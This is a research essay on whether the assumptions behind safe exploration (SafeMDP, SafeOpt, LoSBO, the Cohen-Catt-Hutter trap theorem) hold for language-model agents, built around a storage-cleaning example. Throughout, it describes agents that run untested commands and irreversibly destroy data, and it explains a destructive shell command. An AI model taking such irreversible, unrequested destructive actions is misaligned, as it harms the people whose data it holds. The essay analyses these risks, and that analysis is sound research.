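# Do the assumptions behind safe exploration hold for language-model agents?

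## What safe exploration is and why it needs assumptions

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent can often find out what an action does only by taking it, and some actions do irreparable damage. To explore safely, the agent must avoid unsafe actions while it is still learning about an unknown environment, not only after it has learned.

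Researchers first studied the problem for robots and other machines. It now also concerns language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or a company's software interfaces. Suppose a company asks such an agent to tidy its cloud storage. The agent has listed folders and moved files many times before, but then it finds a command named `compact`, which the company's engineers wrote and never documented, and a settings page with a button labelled "Apply retention policy". Either might free half the disk or erase the only copy of last year's invoices. The agent could try them to find out, but it might lose the invoices by doing so.

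### States, actions and what the agent can see

The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the storage example, the state consists of every file, permission, setting and backup, and every other program that reads from the storage. An action is one command, one click or one call to a tool. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

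The agent never sees the whole state. It sees a listing on a screen, where two folders can look the same even though the payroll program reads from one of them every night. This is called partial observability, and a partially observable Markov decision process adds it to the model. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state and must choose an action based on its observations so far.

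Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) model language-model agents this way in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They divide the agent's actions into text, which doesn't change the environment, and tool actions, which either fetch information or change something. The agent knows that a listing command reads and a deletion command writes, but it doesn't know which `compact` does. Specifying all the states and actions beforehand is also hard. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the environments of language-model agents as more open-ended than traditional simulators, which have predefined states and actions and fixed dynamics.

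### Training, trial and error, and deployment

A language-model agent explores in three places, and a mistake does not cost the same in each.

The first is reinforcement learning during training. The model attempts a task many times, and the training algorithm makes the more successful attempts more likely. The attempts must vary, because the algorithm has nothing to compare if they are all alike. Here the developer chooses the environment and can supply a copy of the storage filled with invented invoices, which the agent can delete without doing harm.

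An agent can also explore by trial and error within a single task, trying another plan when one fails, while the model stays unchanged. *Planarian* (2026) lists repeated attempts at the whole task, tree search, and backtracking after a mistake as common forms. All of them need a way to keep one attempt from interfering with the next and to undo unwanted effects. On a live storage system with no backup, the agent may get only one attempt.

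In deployment, the agent encounters `compact` in the real company, so its first use of the command is also its first test of it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that training only in laboratories where every error is recoverable cannot remove this problem, because sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once people use them. They support this with an argument rather than a measurement, but even one undocumented command, such as `compact`, illustrates the problem.

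An agent can also explore without planning to. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes "premature exploitation", in which agents in an unfamiliar environment often act on what they learned in training before they have found out how that environment works. An agent that runs `compact` because a command of that name was harmless elsewhere is experimenting, whether or not it identifies the command as an experiment in its reasoning.

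### Measuring exploration

During training, the common measure of exploration is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on a few. According to *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), higher entropy supports broader search, and a rapid fall can make behaviour nearly deterministic. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as the agent stopped exploring. Training reinforces successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat them and less likely to try alternatives, and the repeated attempts are then reinforced again. Entropy measures exploration only indirectly, because a model can vary its wording considerably and still issue the same command every time.

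Other measures look only at what the agent does. In each of 30 runs in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work 50 times, each time choosing between two peers, one better than the other. A standard algorithm for such choices mostly chose the better peer but occasionally checked the other. The language-model agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a similar result for searches with a limited number of queries, where simple strategies that explored first and exploited afterwards consistently beat the models.

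Ye and colleagues measure coverage, the share of checkpoints that an agent finds in up to 100 steps when it has no task. The checkpoints for each environment are facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as reachable places, important objects or working functions. Averaged over three simulated environments, the small open model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only finishing tasks. GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the comparison but since superseded, found 89.5%. Some language models can therefore explore well, though training for task success alone can make exploration worse.

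*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer measure. Its agents move through a grid whose cells they can see only by visiting them, looking for subtasks that they must complete in a hidden order. The measure counts steps that no reasonable strategy would include, rather than departures from an ideal route. These steps either bring the agent no nearer to any useful cell or go in circles through cells it already knows. Such a step is an exploration error when the agent has no subtask ready to complete. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rate (R² = 0.947), while errors in using what the agent already knew accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). This result is partly due to the task's design, since an agent cannot complete a subtask that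 it has not found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time but behaved differently, with Gemini visiting more unseen cells in the second half of its runs.

These measures show how much language-model agents explore but not how safely they do it, because none of them includes harm. In the grid, a wrong step only wastes time. An agent that emptied every folder in the company's storage could receive the same coverage score as one that only opened them.

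### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem, as Plaut and colleagues call it, shows why no method can guarantee safety in an environment about which it assumes nothing. Leike (2016) works through the problem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, using two environments. In the first, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it tries one of the actions.

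Performance is usually measured by regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. Over m steps, an agent that picks α has a regret of m in the first environment and 0 in the second, and an agent that picks β has the reverse. Choosing at random does not help. If the agent picks α with probability p, it must use the same p in both environments, since it cannot tell them apart. Its expected regret is then pm in the first and (1 − p)m in the second, and one of these is at least m/2. Likewise, in one of the two environments, the agent goes to hell with a probability of at least one half. More experience cannot help, because the first action determines all later rewards.

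Adding a third action, leaving the button alone, is safe only if the agent knows that doing nothing is safe. That takes prior knowledge, because doing nothing can also cause damage, as when a disk fills up overnight. And if doing nothing earns no reward, an agent that chooses it gives up heaven in both environments.

A better objection is that real actions have names. A language model has read a great deal about commands called `delete` and buttons that mention retention, so the two options are seldom perfectly symmetrical. Names help, but not reliably. When Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless symbols in their task with the steps of cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors than before. A name can make one outcome more probable than another, but a guarantee requires assuming that the names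 are accurate.

### The agent that tries everything

Perhaps the demand is too strict, and the agent only needs to do well eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this idea. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the best possible value and its own value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, which permits serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

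Both definitions judge the agent only from its current position, so past mistakes don't count against it. This matters in environments with traps, which are states or sets of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. Lattimore and Hutter themselves observed that an agent that enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because the trap might contain a large reward.

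Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments that never reset and whose rules change over time. It also assumes that the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption, under which no course of action has a value that approaches 1, meaning that nothing the agent can do will bring it nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

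An event stays "accessible" if some recognisable kind of situation recurs forever, and in that situation a fixed course of action lasting k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε greater than zero. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which it could not destroy itself even if it tried. The second outcome is what "incapacitated" means in the title.

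The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose there is a course of action that the agent could follow in a recurring situation, such as running `compact` on the archive whenever the disk is nearly full, and the agent tries it nine times and never again. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after it. A computer could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class in which the agent must become optimal, and nothing in the agent's history distinguishes it from the real one. Whenever the situation recurs there, the best possible value is 1. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, and by the No Heaven assumption nothing else comes close to the maximum, so the gap between its own value and 1 never closes. This contradicts the agent's optimality. The same reasoning applies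 to any finite number of attempts, so the agent must make infinitely many.

If each attempt causes the event with a probability of at least ε, the chance that n separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If ε is 0.01, this bound is about 0.00004 after a thousand attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which either the event happens or the opportunities for it become too rare to make up any fixed share of the agent's time.

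The theorem holds for any event, including the loss of the company's last copy of the invoices. An agent of this kind will eventually destroy that copy unless it permanently loses the ability to do so, for instance because somebody withdraws its permission to delete.

The theorem rules out any method that guarantees both eventual optimality in every computable environment and avoidance of every disaster that remains within its reach. It describes the limit of infinite time and sets no date, so it does not forecast how the agents that companies now use will behave. An agent that settles on one of two peers after a few rounds is nowhere near trying everything. The theorem also does not apply to every idealised agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, may at some point judge further exploration not worth the risk and stop. Cohen and colleagues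 find this reasonable, and one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it. However, an agent that stops exploring may never learn of something better.

The way to avoid this problem is to narrow the class of environments. The argument works only because the agent cannot rule out that the tenth run of `compact` leads to an extremely high reward, and a designer who knows something about the environment can let the agent rule out such possibilities. Much of reinforcement learning does this by assuming ergodicity, which Cohen and colleagues describe as the condition that the agent can reach every state from every other. Under this assumption, there are no traps and every mistake is recoverable. But a method that relies on it ignores catastrophic failure, so it has no protection when the agent meets a real trap.

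Research on safe exploration keeps the traps and assumes enough to stay out of them. Some methods let the agent consult a mentor, a person or system that it can ask what to do. Others, among them the SafeMDP algorithm, let it learn alone and rest their proofs on three assumptions:

- States that are similar to one another are similarly safe.
- Before it begins to explore, the agent knows some states that are safe.
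- The agent can always get back to those states without passing through an unsafe one.

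## How the guarantee is proved

SafeMDP combines two ideas from earlier research. The first, from work on robots that can break, is the rule that an agent should go only to places it can get back from. The second, from work on problems such as choosing medical treatments, is a way to use measurements at safe points to establish that nearby points are safe too.

### Policies that can always recover

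In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), an agent starts at a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random moment. Its exploration counts as safe if some return policy would then bring it home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.99. This definition formalizes the habit of a novice radio-controlled helicopter pilot, who for a long time keeps the helicopter low enough that switching it off would still land it safely.

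The agent does not know how its environment works, so it holds a belief that assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. A single return policy has to do well across the whole belief. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the way back from some place is up or to the left. A way back certainly exists, but going to that place is still unsafe because the agent would not know which way to turn. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property of policies rather than states. The same action in the same state can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the risk depends on how often the agent goes there.

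Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition, which a computer can check by solving two ordinary planning problems. Any policy that meets this condition is safe, but some safe policies fail it, so the agent may explore less than it safely could. The agent also has to solve both problems again after every step.

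### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) study choices that leave the situation unchanged, so they don't have to consider how to return to an earlier situation. One example is choosing the settings of electrodes that doctors implant to help patients recover from spinal cord injuries. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), and the doctors never want to try one whose value is below a threshold h, because it would hurt the patient.

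Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a "seed set" of settings known to be safe. It measures their values, infers that sufficiently similar settings are also safe, tries some of those, and repeats the process. The proof shows that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one that is nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. If a better setting lies on the far side of an unsafe region, SafeOpt will not find it. Sui and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel treat a more general problem but do not prove that their method converges.

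### SafeMDP step by step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) reintroduces movement between states. The environment has a finite set of states, and each action leads to a single next state that the agent knows in advance. The agent doesn't know the safety function r(s), which assigns a number to each state. (The letter r usually stands for reward, but here it measures safety.) A state is safe if r(s) ≥ h. The agent can measure r(s) only when it is in s, and the measurement is noisy.

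The algorithm repeats four steps.

**Estimate.** It models r as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any group of states have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(s, s′), sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated, and the correlation is usually higher for states that are close together. From the measurements so far, standard formulas give a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including those the agent has never visited. The confidence interval for r(s) is

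μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where β controls the width. The algorithm intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones. As a result the lower end, l(s), never falls and the upper end, u(s), never rises.

**Extend.** Lipschitz continuity means that r changes by at most L times the distance d(s, s′) between two states. The algorithm certifies a state s if the current safe set contains a state s′ for which

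l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The test takes the lowest plausible safety at s′, subtracts the largest possible drop in safety between s′ and s, and checks that the result still meets the threshold.

A certified state joins the safe set only if it is also reachable and returnable. It is reachable if one action leads to it from a state already in the set, and returnable if there is a route from it back to the set that passes only through certified states. To find the returnable states, the algorithm works backwards from the old safe set. It adds every certified state from which one action leads to any of the states collected so far, and repeats this until there are no more to add.

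**Choose what to measure.** The algorithm considers only "expanders", states where a result as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state as safe. Measuring any other state could not enlarge the safe set. The algorithm picks the expander with the widest interval, travels there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts again. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

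### Five states in a row

Suppose five states, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row, one unit apart, with L = 1 and h = 0. The agent starts at state 0, which it knows is safe. It can move back and forth between 0, 1 and 2, and can step from 2 to 3. The only move from 3 is to 4.

Measurements at state 0 give a lower bound of 2.5. The rule gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 for state 1 and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for state 2, so it certifies both. For state 3 it gives −0.5, which is below the threshold. State 1 joins the safe set immediately, and state 2 joins in the next round, when it is one step from a state in the set.

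Suppose the upper bound is 2.8 at state 0 and 3 at state 2. Further measurements at state 0 are useless, because even a value of 2.8 there would not certify state 3. A value of 3 at state 2 would certify both states 3 and 4, so state 2 is an expander. The agent goes there, and its measurements raise the lower bound at state 2 to 1. The rule now gives 1 − 1 = 0 for state 3, which is just enough to certify it. State 4 remains uncertified because the rule gives 1 − 2 = −1.

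State 3 is therefore safe and one step away, but the agent must not enter it. Its only exit leads to a state that might be unsafe, so the agent would have no certified way to leave.

State 4 may be safe and lead straight back to 0. If the lower bound at state 2 had been 2, the rule would also have certified state 4 (2 − 2 = 0), and the agent could have entered 3, continued to 4 and returned to 0. But the agent can't find out whether state 4 is safe, because it could learn more about 4 only from state 3, which it can't enter.

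### The theorem

The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues assumes that r is Lipschitz continuous with constant L and that a number B bounds its roughness in a sense fixed by the kernel. The measurement noise must average zero and stay within a known limit. There must be at least one seed state, every seed state must be safe, and the agent must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the seed set. A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough. Finally, the algorithm must set the width of its intervals in round t by the formula

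βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γₜ is the most information that t measurements could give about r. Under these conditions, two things hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every state the agent passes through is safe.
- After a finite number of measurements, the safe set contains every state that an agent could safely reach if it knew r to within ε, and no state that it could not safely reach if it knew r exactly.

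The proof of safety puts all the chance into a single event, which is that every confidence interval contains the true value, for every state and in every round. The formula for β makes the probability of this event at least 1 − δ. If the event occurs, the rest is induction. The seed states are safe by assumption. If all the states in the set are safe in one round, then for any newly certified state s there is a member s′ of the set with

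h ≤ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≤ r(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≤ r(s).

The first inequality is the certification rule. The second holds because the interval at s′ contains the true value, and the third follows from Lipschitz continuity. The new states are therefore safe too. Reachability and returnability ensure that the agent can travel between any two states in its safe set through certified states alone, so it always has a safe path to its next measurement. The probability 1 − δ applies to the whole run, however long, rather than to each step separately.

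The proof of full exploration considers what happens while the safe set stays the same. Repeated measurements shrink the intervals at the expanders until either the rule certifies a new state that the agent can enter or there is none left to certify. The theorem's bound on the number of measurements this takes grows with the number of safely reachable states and with 1/ε².

"Full" exploration covers only the states the agent can safely reach. In the row of states, if r(2) is exactly 1, exploration is full once the agent knows states 0, 1 and 2, even if state 4 is safe and holds what it was looking for.

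### The rover

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using a real elevation map that covers 120 by 70 metres at one-metre resolution. The rover moves one metre at a time in one of four directions. It can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the experiment sets a more cautious threshold of 25°, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. Safety depends on the move as well as the place, because the rover can drive down slopes that it cannot climb. The algorithm therefore treats each action as an extra state between the current state and the next. One corner of the map has a hill that is too steep for the rover, and another has a crater that the rover can enter but not leave.

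In 525 rounds SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe move. A version without the returnability test soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, and so did a rover that moved at random. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

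The theorem does not cover this run, however. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which aims for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They took the safe set directly from the Gaussian-process intervals and used L only to pick expanders. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration. They say they wanted to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice, and on this map they were. The theorem's formula gives a much larger β. With δ = 0.01, the factor 300 log³(t/δ) alone is about 29,000 at the first measurement, and intervals that wide could keep the rover from leaving its starting point.

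### Assumptions that are easy to miss

The theorem's explicit assumptions are similarity, a safe start and a way back. Others are part of the set-up and are easy to miss.

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where every action leads. In the rover example, "up" is known to move the rover one metre up the map, and only the steepness of that metre is uncertain. An agent with the same kind of knowledge about the company's storage could predict exactly which files `compact` would leave behind, and would be uncertain only about whether that outcome was acceptable. Returnability also depends on this knowledge, because the agent plans its route back before it sets out, and that route may not exist if its model of the transitions is wrong. Moldovan and Abbeel allow unknown transitions, but they calculate the probability of returning from the agent's own belief about those transitions, so the probability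 is only as accurate as the belief.

The set of states must be finite, and the algorithm needs a list of them so that it can apply the rule to each one and search for paths. If the settings vary continuously, users of SafeOpt and related algorithms usually restrict them to a grid of values. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), this becomes impractical when more than about three settings are adjusted at once.

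The agent must also be able to detect falling safety before it reaches an unsafe state. A rover on a safe 20° slope can infer that a 25° slope may be near, but many hazards give no warning. Suppose that r is 1 in every safe state and −1 in every unsafe one, with a threshold of 0, and that neighbouring states are one unit apart. If any safe state has an unsafe neighbour, r drops by 2 over one unit, so L must be at least 2. The best possible lower bound is 1, and 1 − 2 = −1, so the rule never certifies any neighbour. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless because the agent never leaves its seed set. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) excludes all-or-nothing hazards, such as cliffs and rocks, in a footnote, along with hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next.

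Their paper also addresses the hidden assumption that safety does not change over time. SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set, which makes sense on bare rock but not where sunlight, traffic or other people can alter what is safe. The extended algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, adds a second constant that limits how fast safety can change with time, and the rule subtracts this possible change as well. If safety in the row of states can fall by 0.5 per step, a lower bound of 2.5 at state 0 certifies state 2 for the next step (2.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 0) but not for the step after that. The agent therefore needs new measurements to keep a state certified.

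The states the agent came from may also have become unsafe by the time it turns back, so it needs a move into the set of states that will be safe at the next step. It can't know that set yet, so Wachi and colleagues instead use the states that the rule can already certify as safe for that step from older measurements. This makes the agent less likely to be left with no safe move, but it can still happen.

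In 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 states, ST-SafeMDP had no failures, while a version that ignored the passage of time had 36. In a simulation of a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where the lit areas shift over a mission of about 15 days, ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions and the version that ignored time took 17. ST-SafeMDP was also very cautious, recognising only 24% of the safe states as safe. Both simulations again used a fixed β of 2, so they support the method but do not test the guarantee.

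### Can anyone know how smooth the safety function is?

The theorem assumes a bound B on the roughness of the safety function, which both SafeOpt and SafeMDP need to set the width of their intervals. This assumption has proved very hard to check, even for robots, where distances are in metres and slopes change gradually.

The kernel defines a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its simplest members are weighted sums of bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with a bump of weight αᵢ centred at each point xᵢ. The squared norm of such a function is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Roughly speaking, functions with high peaks or rapid wiggles have large norms. If the true function's norm is larger than the user assumed, the intervals can be too narrow. A lower bound l(s′) may then lie above the true value r(s′), in which case the second inequality in the chain fails.

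Engineers can often say how steeply a quantity can change, because steepness has units and a physical cause, but the norm has no such interpretation. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some describe it as a weighted sum of coefficients or a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Numerical methods that work from the function's values generally give lower bounds, but safety requires an upper bound. Users can't find B by trial and error either, because safety has to hold from the first trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe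 in practice as long as safety rests on this bound.

In practice, people have skipped the bound and set the width by hand. Fiedler and colleagues list published systems that multiply the standard deviation by a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, and say they know of no earlier implementation that used the theoretical value. To test the effect of this, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. LoSBO, in the last row, is the method they propose instead.

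| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average over functions | Runs with a violation, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

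On the worst function, SafeOpt with a constant of 2 violated the threshold in 2,862 of its 10,000 runs. With the formula for the width restored but a norm of 2.5 in it, SafeOpt violated the threshold in 1,338 runs. The permitted failure probability in that case was 1%. The average across functions was 0.859%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and a user tuning one machine has only one function. Choosing a very large norm doesn't solve the problem either, because at twice the true value about two-thirds of the runs never started.

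These are artificial functions of one variable, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that hand-set constants have worked on real robots. But they object that this success depends on choosing the constant well, which the user has no safe way to do.

#### A method that needs only a Lipschitz bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test altogether. It needs the constant L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After measuring a value y at a point x′, it certifies any point x for which

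y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If a measurement at state 0 of the earlier row gives 2.8 and the noise never exceeds 0.3, the true value there is at least 2.5, and the rule certifies states 1 and 2 as before. The proof takes one line, since f(x) is at least f(x′) − L · d(x, x′), and f(x′) is at least y − E. It doesn't use probability, so if L and E are right, the algorithm never tries an unsafe point. The Gaussian process still helps to choose what to measure next, but a bad model can now only waste measurements, so users can tune it freely.

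LoSBO loses the other half of the theorem, the guarantee of full exploration. The proof of that guarantee relied on the safe set growing as the intervals shrank, and in LoSBO the safe set no longer depends on the intervals. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, though they encountered none in their experiments, where it usually found better points than SafeOpt did.

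LoSBO also needs a correct L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the function itself and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. They suggest that in practice L may come from physics or a detailed simulation. They advise against estimating it from measurements on the real system, because those measurements would already have to be safe.

#### Estimating the norm from data

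Tokmak and co-workers accept the criticism of SafeOpt but disagree with the remedy. They argue that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. They prefer to learn the norm from measurements as the algorithm runs. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), a first attempt at this, gave a statistical guarantee for the estimated norm but did not prove that the resulting algorithm was safe.

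*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies that proof. In each round, the algorithm generates many random functions from the kernel's family, 1,000 in the experiments, that all fit the measurements so far. It computes their norms, discards a limited number of the largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only raise the bound, and the proof doesn't rely on it. The bound then replaces L in the certification rule, which uses a distance that comes from the kernel.

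The guarantee includes both a confidence level and a probability of safety, because the random functions might be an unlucky sample. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the algorithm has at least a 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, chance of staying safe throughout. The experimental results were better than this guarantee. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimated norm was too low for only two. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

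However, the proof assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues discuss this as the main limitation. There is only one real function, and nobody can sample others from its source, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief that the real function resembles the computer-generated ones. They reply that assuming a norm in advance is also a prior belief, and that theirs at least improves as data come in. That is a fair defence of the method, but its user still has to trust an assumption about a population of functions, where SafeOpt's user has to trust a norm and LoSBO's user a slope.

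Of these, the slope is the easiest to defend where physics constrains it. But a slope is a change per unit of distance, and in all of these experiments the problem already defined distance, as metres on a map or differences between controller settings.

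## Whether similar situations are similarly safe

To infer whether one state is safe from what it knows about others, an agent needs a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two states, before it starts to explore. Safety must also change slowly enough over that distance for one safe state to be evidence about another. A rover can get distances from its map without knowing how steep the ground is. The company's storage has no such map, so somebody must decide how far `compact` is from each command the agent has already run, without knowing what `compact` does.

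### The certified radius

Every safety function r on a finite set of states is Lipschitz continuous for some constant L, provided the metric puts different states some positive distance apart. For each pair of different states, we can divide the difference in safety by the distance between them. The largest quotient is a valid L, because safety changes no faster than that between any two states. Assuming Lipschitz continuity therefore restricts the safety function only if L is also assumed to be small.

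SafeMDP's certification rule, l − L · d ≥ h, shows how small it has to be. The rule is equivalent to

d ≤ (l − h) / L,

and the right-hand side is the certified radius, the safe state's margin above the threshold divided by L. In the row of five states, a lower bound of 2.5 with L = 1 gave a radius of 2.5, which took in two neighbours. With L = 5 the radius would have been 0.5, and the agent would never have left state 0.

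L also applies to the whole space, so a single pair of nearby states with very different values can shrink the certified radius everywhere. Suppose a safe state with value a lies at distance δ from an unsafe state with value b. Then L is at least (a − b)/δ, which is more than (a − h)/δ because b is below h. Every state whose lower bound is a or less therefore has a certified radius smaller than δ, even if it is far from any unsafe state.

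### One space

For an agent that types commands, the simplest metric is edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one command into another. Consider these two:

- `rm -rf build/*`
- `rm -rf build /*`

The command `rm` deletes files. With the options `-rf`, it also deletes folders and their contents, without a confirmation prompt. The symbol `*` matches every non-hidden name in a folder. The command `rm -rf build/*` therefore empties the folder `build`, which in software projects usually holds files that can be regenerated. With one extra space, `rm -rf build /*` deletes `build` itself and then everything at the root of the disk that the user has permission to delete.

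Suppose the first command has a safety of 1, the second has −1, and the threshold is 0. Safety falls by 2 over a distance of 1, so L is at least 2. If all safety values lie between −1 and 1, L is exactly 2, because different commands are at least one edit apart. The lower bound on the first command's safety can be at most 1, so the certified radius is at most 0.5, which includes no other command. Scoring the disastrous command less harshly doesn't help. Even at −0.01, L would be at least 1.01 and the radius at most 0.99, still short of the nearest command.

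GNU's *Treating / specially*, part of the documentation for the version of `rm` on most Linux systems, warns about this kind of slip, noting that `rm -rf / tmp/junk` may remove every file on the system. GNU's `rm` normally won't delete `/`, the root of the disk, unless the user adds the option `--no-preserve-root`. This safeguard adds 18 characters to the difference between a harmless command and a disastrous one, so designers can make an interface smoother in the sense that the theorem needs. However, the safeguard doesn't cover `/*`. The shell, the program that reads the command line, replaces `/*` with a list of the top-level folders before `rm` starts, and none of those folders is `/`. L depends on the worst pair, so protecting only one pair leaves it unchanged.

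Edsger Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* argued that no meaningful metric in computing will ever match small changes with small effects. When somebody challenged this, he gave a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992). In a store of n bits, the smallest change is flipping one bit. If each flip moves the stored value by at most 1, then any two values are at most n apart, because n flips can turn any configuration into any other. Ten bits could then hold only the numbers from 0 to 10, whereas ordinary binary notation uses them for 0 to 1,023. Flipping some bits must therefore change the value a lot, unless people use exponentially more storage.

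The proof is about stored numbers and doesn't apply directly to safety, which can stay between −1 and 1 however many commands there are. But it does explain why we should expect steep pairs. Command languages are compact, so a single character often determines what a command applies to.

Edit distance also puts commands with the same effect far apart. `rm -rf build` and `find build -delete` remove the same folder, yet they are more than ten edits apart, so an agent could infer little about one from experience with the other. That error is wasteful but not dangerous, because a metric endangers the agent only when it puts a safe state and an unsafe one too close together for the L that the agent uses.

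### Distance by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two ways of deleting `build` could be close together when measured by the distance between their embeddings. But the commands with `build/*` and `build /*` would probably also be close, since they share nearly all their text and people use them in the same kinds of conversation.

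Embeddings also have many dimensions, often hundreds, and a ball with a small certified radius covers little of the space. Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the radius is 0.25. Each ball fits inside a smaller cube with sides of 0.5, so covering the whole cube takes at least 2ⁿ balls in n dimensions, which is about a thousand for 10 dimensions and over a billion for 30. Real commands occupy only a small part of the space, which reduces the number, but nobody knows in advance which part an unfamiliar command will fall in.

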